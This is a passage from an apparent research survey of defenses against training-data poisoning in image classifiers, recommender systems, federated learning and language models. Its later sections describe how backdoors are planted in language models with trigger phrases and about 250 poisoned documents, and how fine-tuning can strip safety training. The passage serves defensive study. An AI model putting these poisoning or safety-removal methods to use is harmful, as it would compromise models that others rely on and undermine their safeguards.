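Other researchers have had less success with EPIC. Han and colleagues found that it discarded about 40% of CIFAR-10 when training from scratch, but only about 60 of the 500 poisons. Discarding 40% of the images at random would have removed about 200 poisons. The 60 may include most of the effective poisons, and attack success at $\varepsilon = 16$ did fall from 95% to 5%. But on TinyImageNet, EPIC discarded 40,000 of 100,000 images and Bullseye Polytope still succeeded 30% of the time, the same as without a defense.

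### Friendly Noise: blurring what the attacker tuned

Friendly Noise comes from the same three researchers as EPIC, so most of the favorable comparisons come from one group. It starts from a different observation, that a poison's gradient has to be very different from the original picture's even though the attacker may change each pixel only slightly. Such poisons can exist only where small changes to the image change the gradient sharply, so another small change will probably spoil the gradient match.

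The defense therefore adds noise to every training image. Part of it is "friendly" noise, which is as large as possible without changing the network's prediction. For image $x_i$ the program looks for

$$\nu_i = \arg\min_{\lVert \nu \rVert_\infty \le \zeta}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_\theta(x_i + \nu)\,\Vert\, f_\theta(x_i)\big) - \lambda \lVert \nu \rVert_2$$

The first term measures how far the predicted probabilities move. The second rewards large noise, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The program computes this noise once, after five passes, and keeps it for the rest of the training. Each image also gets new random noise in every pass. Both kinds of noise are limited to 16, so a pixel value can change by up to 32, twice the attacker's bound.

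Liu and colleagues report no successful gradient matching attacks at $\varepsilon = 16$ and 91.5% accuracy after 37 minutes of training. Adversarial poisoning training gave the same protection and almost the same accuracy but took 4 hours and 30 minutes.

A defender worried only about gradient matching could apparently skip the method's optimization and use uniform random noise. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, noise drawn uniformly from values up to 32 also stopped every attack and left accuracy at 91.6%. Other kinds of random noise lowered accuracy by about two points more, which is why they emphasize the benefit of combining the parts of the method.

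Friendly Noise is much weaker in the transfer setting, where Bullseye Polytope still succeeded in 35% of trials. Clean accuracy also dropped from 92.1% to 79.4%. Adversarial poisoning training scored nine points higher, but it had the advantage of a defended base network. Accuracy with Friendly Noise was probably low because the frozen layers had not been trained on noisy images, and the last layer can't make up for the distorted features they produce. Random noise alone did little in Geiping and colleagues' transfer test, where 90% of attacks still succeeded.

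### Private training and filters

Differentially private training comes from research on privacy, where the aim is to prevent a model from revealing whether any one person's data was in the training set. A model that hardly depends on any single example should also be hard to poison. The version in these tests shortens the batch gradient $g$ if its length exceeds a limit $C$ and then adds random noise $\xi$ before each update:

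$$\tilde{g} = g \cdot \min\!\Big(1,\; \frac{C}{\lVert g \rVert}\Big) + \xi$$

Adding noise takes almost no extra time, but it harms everything the network learns. In Yang and colleagues' test, it cut the success of gradient matching from 25% to 2%, and accuracy from 92.5% to 70.3%. It did worse in the transfer setting, where Bullseye Polytope still succeeded 85% of the time with enough noise to lower accuracy to 69.8%. Geiping and colleagues suggest that privacy is too broad a goal, since it protects against any change to the data, while a poisoner needs very particular changes.

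Filters differ in how they pick out suspicious images. *Spectral Signatures* finds the direction in which the features of a class vary most and removes the images that lie farthest out along it. *Activation Clustering* splits each class into two groups by their features and treats the smaller one as poisoned. *Deep k-NN* compares each image with the training images whose features are most similar and removes it if most of them have a different label.

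Feature collision poisons are easy to filter because they cluster around the target and away from their own class. In Geiping and colleagues' tests against Bullseye Polytope in the transfer setting, Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering both stopped every attack. They took under ten minutes and lowered accuracy by less than one point, so they clearly outperformed adversarial poisoning training. However, the researchers gave Spectral Signatures the exact number of poisons, which a real defender wouldn't know. According to their appendix, they didn't give Activation Clustering this number. Deep k-NN also used it, but 75% of attacks still succeeded against that defense.

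When a model is trained from scratch, the poisons don't collide with the target, and the filters work less well. Against gradient matching at $\varepsilon = 8$, Spectral Signatures only reduced the attack's success rate from 25% to 17%. Activation Clustering reduced it to 9% but also lowered accuracy by eight points. Filters also require the poisons to be a minority. When half of a class carried a visible patch, these two filters cut accuracy to about 80% and failed to remove the backdoor.

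An attacker can also choose a recipe that is harder to filter. *Bullseye Polytope* reports that its poisons survive Deep k-NN much better than Convex Polytope's when the defender sets the filter cautiously.

Han and colleagues obtained far better results with Deep k-NN, which reduced gradient matching's success rate from 95% to 10% at $\varepsilon = 16$. But accuracy also fell from 94.9% to 90.1%, although the filter removed only about 225 of 50,000 images. Losing so few images can hardly explain a drop of almost five points, so the defended networks probably trained under different conditions, and that alone could have disrupted the poisons. The same doubt applies to all the from-scratch results in that comparison, including those for EPIC.

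Han and colleagues' own filter, SAGE, compares each training image with a few examples that an expert has already checked. With 20 clean images and two confirmed poisons, it kept the success rates of all three targeted recipes on CIFAR-10 at or below 5% while discarding no more than 2% of the data. Training a reusable feature extractor takes half an hour, and filtering the dataset then takes four minutes. But a defender who has two confirmed poisons already knows about the attack, and Han and colleagues cite a test in which professional inspectors missed over 86% of poisons of this kind. SAGE therefore seems most useful for cleaning up after an incident.

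### Purifying the images

Purification keeps every training image but alters it to try to remove any poison while preserving the picture. Bhat, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *PureGen*, change each image in many small, partly random steps to make it more likely under a generative model trained on natural images. They claim that the method works even if the generative model's own training data contained poisons. Zhou, Lv and colleagues (2024), in *DataElixir*, apply purification to backdoors. They clean images with a diffusion model, a common type of image generator, and treat a change in an image's predicted label during cleaning as a sign of poisoning.

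*PUREVQ-GAN*, by several of the researchers behind PureGen, replaces the hundreds of steps with one. A network divides the image into an 8 by 8 grid and describes each cell by the closest of 512 stored patterns, and a second network redraws the picture from these descriptions. Choosing one pattern out of 512 takes 9 bits, so the whole image has to fit into

$$64 \cdot 9 = 576 \text{ bits} = 72 \text{ bytes}$$

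compared with 3,072 bytes for the original. There is little room for a poison in that, although there isn't much room for the picture either.

The paper compares these methods with EPIC, Friendly Noise and ordinary JPEG compression:

| Defense | Gradient matching, success (accuracy) | Bullseye Polytope in fine-tuning, success (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% (94.8%) | 46% (89.8%) |
| EPIC | 10% (85.1%) | 42% (82.0%) |
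| Friendly Noise | 0% (91.2%) | 8% (87.8%) |
| JPEG compression | 0% (90.0%) | 0% (90.4%) |
| PureGen, diffusion version | 0% (90.9%) | 0% (91.5%) |
| PureVQ-GAN | 0% (92.8%) | 0% (91.4%) |

EPIC does far worse here than in Yang and colleagues' own fine-tuning test, where it stopped every attack and the model had 92.4% accuracy. Friendly Noise performs well. The most interesting result is that JPEG compression, which every computer can already do, stopped both attacks completely.

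That is a reason to doubt the test, because the attackers apparently didn't prepare for any of the defenses, and poisons made without a defense in mind are fragile. An attacker who expects JPEG compression could try to account for it when crafting the poisons, as gradient matching already does for random cropping and flipping. Purification by random steps may be harder to prepare for, but the comparison doesn't test this.

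It's also unclear how much time PureVQ-GAN saves compared with adversarial poisoning training, which the paper's comparison leaves out. The paper reports that PureVQ-GAN purifies images more than 50 times faster than methods with hundreds of steps. But the purifier has 300 million parameters, about 27 times as many as the ResNet-18 it protects, and it has to be trained first. The paper doesn't report how long that takes.

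### When the extra cost buys something

For a small network, four hours on one graphics card is no great expense, and the loss of accuracy matters more. Suppose that $p$ is the chance that the training data contains a targeted attack, $\Delta r$ is the reduction in its success rate, $\Delta a$ is the loss in clean accuracy, and $M$ is the number of images the network will classify. If a successful attack does as much harm as $H$ ordinary errors, the defense reduces total harm when

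$$p \cdot \Delta r \cdot H > \Delta a \cdot M$$

If a model has a million images to classify and a 1% chance of being attacked, Liu and colleagues' results, taken at face value, imply that the defense is worthwhile at $s = 0.25$ when a successful attack is at least as bad as about 380,000 ordinary errors. At $s = 0.75$, the threshold is almost 3 million. Friendly Noise has an only slightly lower threshold, because it loses nearly as much accuracy. Thresholds this high rule out the stronger settings for a photo-sorting service. For a system that checks a few thousand people a year at a secure door, the threshold is several hundred times lower, and the harm from one false acceptance could easily exceed it.

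Adversarial poisoning training takes seven times as long as Friendly Noise, so a defender who wants full protection from gradient matching when training from scratch has little reason to choose it. The case for it is stronger when the attacker may use other recipes, since it did better than Friendly Noise against MetaPoison and both feature-based attacks. Its creators also tested it against adaptive attackers, whereas Yang and colleagues only describe how an attacker might adapt to EPIC, by crafting effective poisons that cluster together.

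Filtering is also harder when the poison budget is large. If an attacker has altered every dog picture, the filter has no clean ones for comparison. Geiping and colleagues found that training on simulated poisons still meaningfully reduced the attack's success rate.

Adversarial poisoning training is easiest to justify for a released network whose users retrain only the last layer, since they inherit much of the protection. They also inherit the three-point loss of accuracy: in Geiping and colleagues' test of this arrangement, the user's network had a clean accuracy of 88.7%. A filter can't offer the same protection, because it cleans only the developer's data and misses poisons in the data that users add later.

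## Simulated poisoning in recommender systems, federated learning and language models

Shops and streaming services recommend products based on what their users have clicked, bought or watched. An attacker who wants to promote a product can open fake accounts that interact with it and with other products, so that the system learns to recommend it to people who like the others. The attacker is usually limited by the number of fake accounts and the number of products each one may interact with. The perturbation bound has no direct equivalent here because there are no pixels to alter.

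The attacker's problem still has two levels, as it does for images. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, write it in essentially this form:

$$\min_{D_f}\; L_{\text{atk}}(\theta^*, D_r) \quad \text{such that} \quad \theta^* \in \arg\min_{\theta}\; L_{\text{rec}}(\theta,\, D_r \cup D_f)$$

Here $D_r$ contains the real users' records and $D_f$ contains the fake users' records. The operator trains on both by minimizing the ordinary loss $L_{\text{rec}}$. The attacker's loss $L_{\text{atk}}$ is low when the trained system recommends the promoted product to many real users.

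### Fake users that help

In *Fight Fire with Fire*, Wu, Lian and colleagues (2021) proposed a defense for recommender systems that they also named "adversarial poisoning training" (APT). It differs from Geiping and colleagues' defense for images, and from here on APT refers only to the recommender method.

Earlier adversarial training for recommenders made small changes to the inputs or parameters. Wu and colleagues object that poisoners add fake users instead. APT therefore adds fake users too, but it chooses them to lower the model's training loss. These users are meant to help the model, which learns from them, whereas the image defense trains its network to classify correctly despite harmful simulated poisons.

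To choose them, the defender has to estimate how each candidate would change the training loss. Retraining the system for every candidate would take far too long, so Wu and colleagues use an approximation. The standard tool for such estimates is the influence function. Let $J(\theta)$ be the loss on the existing data, and suppose that the operator minimizes $J$ plus a penalty on large parameters. If a new user $z$ with loss $\ell(z, \theta)$ enters the data with a small weight $w$, the loss on the existing data changes at the rate

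$$\frac{dJ}{dw} = -\nabla J(\theta)^{\mathsf T}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z, \theta)$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the quantity that the operator minimizes. The product $-H^{-1}\nabla\ell$ gives the direction in which the new user moves the parameters, and $\nabla J$ converts this movement into a change in the loss. A helpful user makes the result negative. An attacker can use the same formula with $L_{\text{atk}}$ in place of $J$.

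A model with a single parameter shows how a fake user can lower the loss $J$ of the real users. Suppose $J = \tfrac12(\theta - 2)^2$ and the penalty is $\tfrac12\theta^2$. The best value for the real users is 2, but training with the penalty gives $\theta = 1$, where $J$ is 0.5. A fake user with an exaggerated taste has the loss $\tfrac12(\theta - 4)^2$. At $\theta = 1$, $\nabla J = -1$, $H = 2$ and $\nabla\ell = -3$, so the formula gives $-1.5$. With a weight of 0.1, this user should lower $J$ to 0.35, and exact retraining gives 0.37.

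The fake user helps here by undoing part of the penalty. If the system had already minimized $J$ exactly, $\nabla J$ would be zero and no fake user could improve the fit, so the method works only if the model doesn't yet fit its data as well as it could. The existing data may also include the attacker's accounts, and fake users that improve the overall fit could then help the model fit those accounts too.

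Wu and colleagues prove that APT can raise the upper bound on the system's robustness to poisoning, which makes greater robustness possible but doesn't guarantee it. Their evidence that it works in practice comes from experiments with five attacks and four datasets (FilmTrust, Yelp and two sizes of MovieLens, a collection of film ratings). They report that APT improved robustness significantly more than competing defenses and that the model usually also generalized better. The image defense, by contrast, consistently lowered clean accuracy. A later journal paper, *Influence-Driven Data Poisoning for Robust Recommender Systems* (Wu, Lian and colleagues, 2023), starts from the same premise that an operator can't simply stop new profiles from entering the data.

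### APT against stronger attacks

Xie and colleagues tested APT five years later, on MovieLens-1M. Their own contribution is SharpAP, an attack component that makes existing attacks transfer better to unfamiliar recommenders. The idea comes from adversarial training. The attacker trains a surrogate, shifts its parameters slightly in the direction that weakens the attack most, and then improves the fake users against the shifted surrogate, which makes the poisons less dependent on the exact surrogate.

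The researchers added 60 fake users to about 6,000 real ones. The table shows attacks that promote films to one group of users. The scores are the researchers' measure of the attacks' success. The last column, calculated from the other three, gives the share of the attack's effect that APT removed.

| Attack | Recommender | No attack | Undefended | With APT | Effect removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
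| RevAdv | BPR | 0.0112 | 0.0153 | 0.0128 | 61% |
| RevAdv with SharpAP | BPR | 0.0112 | 0.0362 | 0.0279 | 33% |
| RevAdv | LightGCN | 0.0351 | 0.0498 | 0.0458 | 27% |
| RevAdv with SharpAP | LightGCN | 0.0351 | 0.0626 | 0.0574 | 19% |

APT reduced the attack's effect in every row, but by more than half only for the older attack on the simpler recommender. The last column is based on the assumption that APT would leave the score unchanged without an attack, but Xie and colleagues don't report whether it does. They also tested attacks that promoted films to all users. APT lowered these films' hit ratio, the rate at which they appear among a user's top ten recommendations, by 2% to 15%. These reductions look small partly because some users would have been recommended the films anyway.

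Xie and colleagues conclude that the defenses are effective because they weakened every attack. That conclusion is generous, because adding SharpAP to RevAdv strengthens the attack far more than APT weakens it, even though SharpAP was not designed to defeat APT.

### Protecting the users who are easiest to mislead

In *Improving the Shortest Plank*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024) returned to changing the parameters directly, the approach that Wu and colleagues had criticized. A typical recommender learns an embedding, or list of numbers, for every user and every item, and recommends the items whose embeddings best fit the user's. Ordinary adversarial training for recommenders shifts these embeddings in the direction that raises the loss most, by the same distance for everyone, and trains the system to recommend well despite the shift.

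Zhang and colleagues found that a given attack affects only a minority of users. They trained recommenders on poisoned data from Gowalla, a service where people recorded the places they visited, and regularly checked which users had one of the attacker's items among their top 50 recommendations. The set of affected users changed during training, and users with a low training loss were more likely to be affected. A model that has learned a user's habits in detail has also learned more of the false connections the attacker planted.

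Their method, vulnerability-aware training or VAT, therefore shifts the embeddings of well-fitted users further. With $\Theta$ for all the embeddings and $\Delta_u$ for the shift that user $u$ receives, it minimizes

$$L(\Theta) + \lambda \max_{\lVert \Delta_u \rVert \le \rho g_u} L(\Theta + \Delta)$$

The number $\rho$ sets the general size of the shifts, $\lambda$ sets the weight of the adversarial part, and $g_u$ lies between 0 and 1. The formula for $g_u$ in the paper seems to contain a mistake. It applies the sigmoid function $\sigma$ to the inverse of the user's relative loss, $\big((L_u - \bar L)/\bar L\big)^{-1}$, where $L_u$ is the user's loss and $\bar L$ the average. A user with half the average loss would then get a factor of 0.12, and one with twice the average would get 0.73, the opposite of what the method is for. Zhang and colleagues presumably meant a minus sign instead of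 the exponent:

$$g_u = \sigma\!\left(-\frac{L_u - \bar L}{\bar L}\right)$$

This gives 0.62 and 0.27, so the well-fitted user gets the larger shift.

The next table shows the hit ratio, in percent, of the attacker's items among users' top 50 recommendations. The recommender is LightGCN, and the hit ratio without an attack is zero.

| Attack | Gowalla: none | Gowalla: equal shifts | Gowalla: VAT | Yelp: none | Yelp: equal shifts | Yelp: VAT |
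|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.234 | 0.090 | 0.089 | 0.381 | 0.291 | 0.082 |
| Bandwagon | 0.639 | 0.332 | 0.259 | 1.286 | 1.052 | 0.694 |
| DP | 0.231 | 0.190 | 0.141 | 0.451 | 0.370 | 0.365 |
| Rev | 0.718 | 0.655 | 0.456 | 1.761 | 1.139 | 0.927 |

In the Random attack, the fake users interact with the promoted items and a random selection of others. In the Bandwagon attack, the others are popular items. The DP and Rev attacks calculate the best choices. VAT has the lowest rate in every test shown, but its lead over equal shifts is tiny in two of them.

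Zhang and colleagues report that VAT reduces the average success of attacks by 21.53%. This figure matches VAT's average improvement over the best competing defense across all 22 tests, if the two tests in which a competitor did better count as zero. Compared with no defense, the reduction is usually much larger.

VAT also made the recommendations better. On clean Gowalla data, the rate at which one simple recommender placed items users had actually chosen in its top 20 was 11.4% without adversarial training, 13.1% with equal shifts and 13.4% with VAT. Most of this improvement therefore comes from adversarial training in general, and only a little from treating users differently.

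The finding about well-fitted users raises doubts about APT, which adds fake users to improve the fit. It doesn't refute APT, because Zhang and colleagues compared users within one model rather than different models. But Xie and colleagues also tested PamaCF, a defense that adapts the size of the shift to each user's embedding, and attacks scored lower against it than against APT in 22 of 24 comparisons. For recommenders, a simulation apparently doesn't have to resemble the real attack to be useful. This result is weaker than it would be for images, because none of the tested methods simulates hostile fake users, which would be the closest counterpart of Geiping and colleagues' defense.

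### Simulated attackers in federated learning

In federated learning, many participants, such as phones or hospitals, train a shared model without pooling their data. A server sends out the current parameters $\theta$, each of $K$ participants trains on its own data and returns a change $\Delta_k$, and the server applies the average:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \Delta_k$$

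An attacker who controls one participant out of 100 and wants to move the model by $v$ can return $100v$. The server can cap the size of each change or discard outliers, but strict limits also slow learning from honest participants, and an attacker who knows the limits can stay just below them.

In federated learning, the server never sees the training data, so it can't turn any of it into simulated poisons. Honest participants could do so with their own data, but a malicious one would skip that step. The server can instead simulate the attackers.

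This is the idea behind the meta-Stackelberg defenses of Li, Zheng and co-authors. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it. Here the server leads and the attacker follows. The defender first trains against simulated attackers and then adapts to the real one during use. In outline, the defender looks for a starting strategy $\pi$ that solves

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\Big[\, C\big(\pi_\xi,\; b_\xi(\pi_\xi)\big) \Big]$$

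where $\xi$ is the type of attacker, $\pi_\xi$ is the strategy after a short period of adaptation to that type, $b_\xi$ is the attacker's best response, and $C$ measures the damage. The word "meta" refers to this aim of finding a strategy that adapts quickly, instead of one that is already best against any particular attacker.

The simulated attackers are hostile, as in adversarial poisoning training, but the result is a set of rules for the server rather than a robust network. The defender can also keep responding after the real attack begins. In the image version, the attacker's images are fixed before training, and the defender never learns whether the simulation resembled them.

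However, the server needs feedback to adapt. It can detect an availability attack from a drop in accuracy, but a hidden trigger barely changes accuracy, so the server needs another way to estimate that kind of damage. It also needs to simulate the participants' data well, because a strategy that works on one kind of data may be too strict or too lax for another.

### A harmless backdoor that overrides a hidden one

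Language models can acquire backdoors when developers fine-tune them on data from outsiders. In *P2P* (short for "poison-to-poison"), Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) defend against this by planting a second backdoor that the defender controls.

Suppose that the model has to label film reviews as negative (0) or positive (1). The defender takes 20% to 30% of the training reviews, makes a copy of each with a fixed phrase added, and gives the copies new labels. Negative becomes 2 and positive becomes 3. With $n$ classes, the rule is

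$$i \;\rightarrow\; i + n$$

The defender then fine-tunes the model on both the original reviews and the copies. Once deployed, the system adds the phrase to every incoming review, considers only the new labels, and translates 2 back to "negative" and 3 to "positive". For tasks with written answers, the defender puts a fixed prefix before the answer instead of changing a label.

The model has learned to answer 0 when the attacker's trigger is present, and 2 or 3, depending on what the review says, when the defender's phrase is present. When both are present, the phrase is supposed to override the trigger because the system no longer uses the answers the trigger leads to.

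P2P inserts harmless data rather than imitating an attack, and it doesn't teach the model to ignore poisons, which is the purpose of adversarial poisoning training. The backdoor may remain and could work again if somebody runs the model without the phrase. Protection therefore depends on whoever operates the model, whereas a network trained with simulated poisons stays protected when others download it.

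Zhao and colleagues tested standard backdoors, most of which poisoned 2% of the training data. The ranges in this table cover all the attacks and both language models in each test.

| Task | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, P2P | Clean accuracy, undefended | Clean accuracy, P2P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting news by topic | 92–99% | 0–2% | 91–93% | 90–93% |
| Judging customer reviews | 97–100% | 3–20% | 91–94% | 91–93% |
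| Mathematical problems | 85–94% | 0–0.8% | 73–77% | 72–78% |

These are large reductions with almost no loss of accuracy. The 20% attack success rate on customer reviews is higher than ordinary mistakes would explain, since the model misjudges only about 8% of clean reviews. Under the paper's theory, attack success should ideally fall to zero as training continues, so some part of the theory doesn't fit this case.

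One possible reason is that the copies can be poisoned too, because the algorithm draws the reviews to copy from the same untrusted dataset. If 200 of 10,000 reviews contain the attacker's trigger and the defender copies a quarter of the data, about 50 copies will contain both the trigger and the defender's phrase, with the attacker's label translated into the new labels. The model could then learn the attack in its new form. Elsewhere the paper suggests that a defender could generate the reviews for copying or collect them separately, which would avoid this problem. It lists the safety of these examples among its limitations.

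The earlier defenses in the comparison often stopped some attacks and failed against others. Onion, which looks for out-of-place words, cut the success rate of one backdoor in film reviews from 100% to 26% but left another, which uses a whole sentence as its trigger, at 94%. P2P brought both below 7%. None of these attackers designed a trigger to evade P2P. An attacker who guessed the defender's phrase could put it in the poisoned training data alongside their own trigger, but the tests didn't cover this.

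### Rehearsing harmful fine-tuning

If a developer trains a language model to refuse dangerous requests and then lets other people fine-tune it, their data can undo that training. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, distinguish this change from a backdoor because it needs no trigger. The model becomes more willing to comply with harmful requests, or starts to refuse harmless ones.

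The developer can't supervise that later fine-tuning but can simulate it beforehand. Let $L_{\text{safe}}$ be the loss on examples of safe behavior and $L_{\text{harm}}$ the loss on harmful answers, which is low when the model gives such answers readily. A simple version of the idea is

$$\min_{\theta}\; L_{\text{safe}}(\theta) + \lambda\Big[ L_{\text{harm}}(\theta) - L_{\text{harm}}\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)\big) \Big]$$

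The bracket measures how much an attacker would gain from one training step of size $\alpha$ on harmful answers, and the developer tries to make this gain small. For a small step it is approximately

$$\alpha\, \lVert \nabla L_{\text{harm}}(\theta) \rVert^2$$

so halving the gradient reduces the gain from that step to a quarter. But an attacker can take thousands of steps with any $\alpha$ they like, and the gradient may grow again as soon as the parameters have moved. Simulating a single step is also a weakness of the image defense. It matters more here because the attacker now controls the training itself and can continue until the protection gives way.

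Booster is close to this formula. TAR and Vaccine also simulate harmful changes to the model during training. TAR does this with longer fine-tuning attacks, while Vaccine perturbs the model's internal representations during safety training so that later drift affects them less.

Li and colleagues class Vaccine as a method that immunizes a model before fine-tuning. They test representative attacks and defenses from before, during and after fine-tuning under the same conditions, and find that a defense from one phase rarely works against attacks from another. How well a defense works also depends on the model's architecture and on whether the model has already had safety training. The results were better for images, where simulating gradient matching also protected against several other poisoning recipes. Those recipes resembled one another, though, whereas attacks on language models range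 from poisoned examples to edited parameters.

They also find that entirely harmless training examples can weaken a model's safety training, so a developer who simulates only harmful fine-tuning hasn't prepared the model for this case.

### 250 documents for any size of model

Attackers can also poison a language model before fine-tuning, when developers train it on text from the web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attacker needs nearly the same number of poisoned samples even when a model trains on more text. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need a certain percentage of the text, which would make large models harder to poison because they train on more of it.

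Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document consisted of the beginning of an ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens (word fragments). A successful attack makes the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appears. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data for a model with 13 billion parameters.

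The same pattern appeared with a trigger that switches the model's language from English to German, and with fine-tuning data that make a model comply with harmful requests when the trigger is present. In each case, the number of poisons mattered much more than their share of the data. Today's leading models are larger than the ones in these experiments, and it is not known whether the pattern holds for them.

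The earlier calculation for images suggests why more clean data didn't help. Clean examples offset poisons only if they share the same features, and a rare trigger phrase appears in no clean document, however much text the developer adds. But the calculation is too simple, because it implies that a single poison would succeed, whereas 100 documents were not enough. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of training steps with poisoned data before it learns the behavior. Consistent with this, the attack needed more poisons in total when each batch contained many of them.

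A defender who wants to simulate such attacks would therefore have to supply the missing counterexamples by inserting invented triggers into clean text and training the model to continue normally. The defender has almost no chance of guessing the real trigger, because a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens allows $8 \times 10^{15}$ triggers of three tokens. Even if a text of 260 billion tokens, the amount used for the largest models in the study, consisted entirely of such triggers, it could contain only about one in 92,000 of them. The defense would work only if the model learned to disregard strange phrases in general. The patch experiments with images suggest that this may not generalize well, since training on random noise protected much less against a logo than against a noise pattern.

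If a fixed number of documents can teach a model of any size a harmful behavior, perhaps a fixed number can also teach it a protective one, and the defender's work wouldn't have to grow with the dataset. This is speculation, and P2P offers only limited support for it. When P2P used few of the defender's own examples, it still suppressed the backdoor, but the model's accuracy fell.

Adversarial poisoning training crafts new poisoned images in every batch, but none of these language-model defenses does the same with text. P2P prepares its examples once, before training. Booster, TAR and Vaccine simulate an attack while the model trains, but they act on its parameters or internal representations without changing the text.

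Gradient-based poisoning is harder with text than with images. A pixel value can go from 100 to 103, but no word is a small step away from "dog", so a program has to try out whole replacements or settle for changes to embeddings that correspond to no real word. Simulating gradient matching also slows training, which took 10 to 16 times as long on images. If the same factor applied to the model with 13 billion parameters, the defended training run would take as much compute as ordinary training on roughly 2.6 to 4.2 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning uses much less data, so the defense is more practical to try there.
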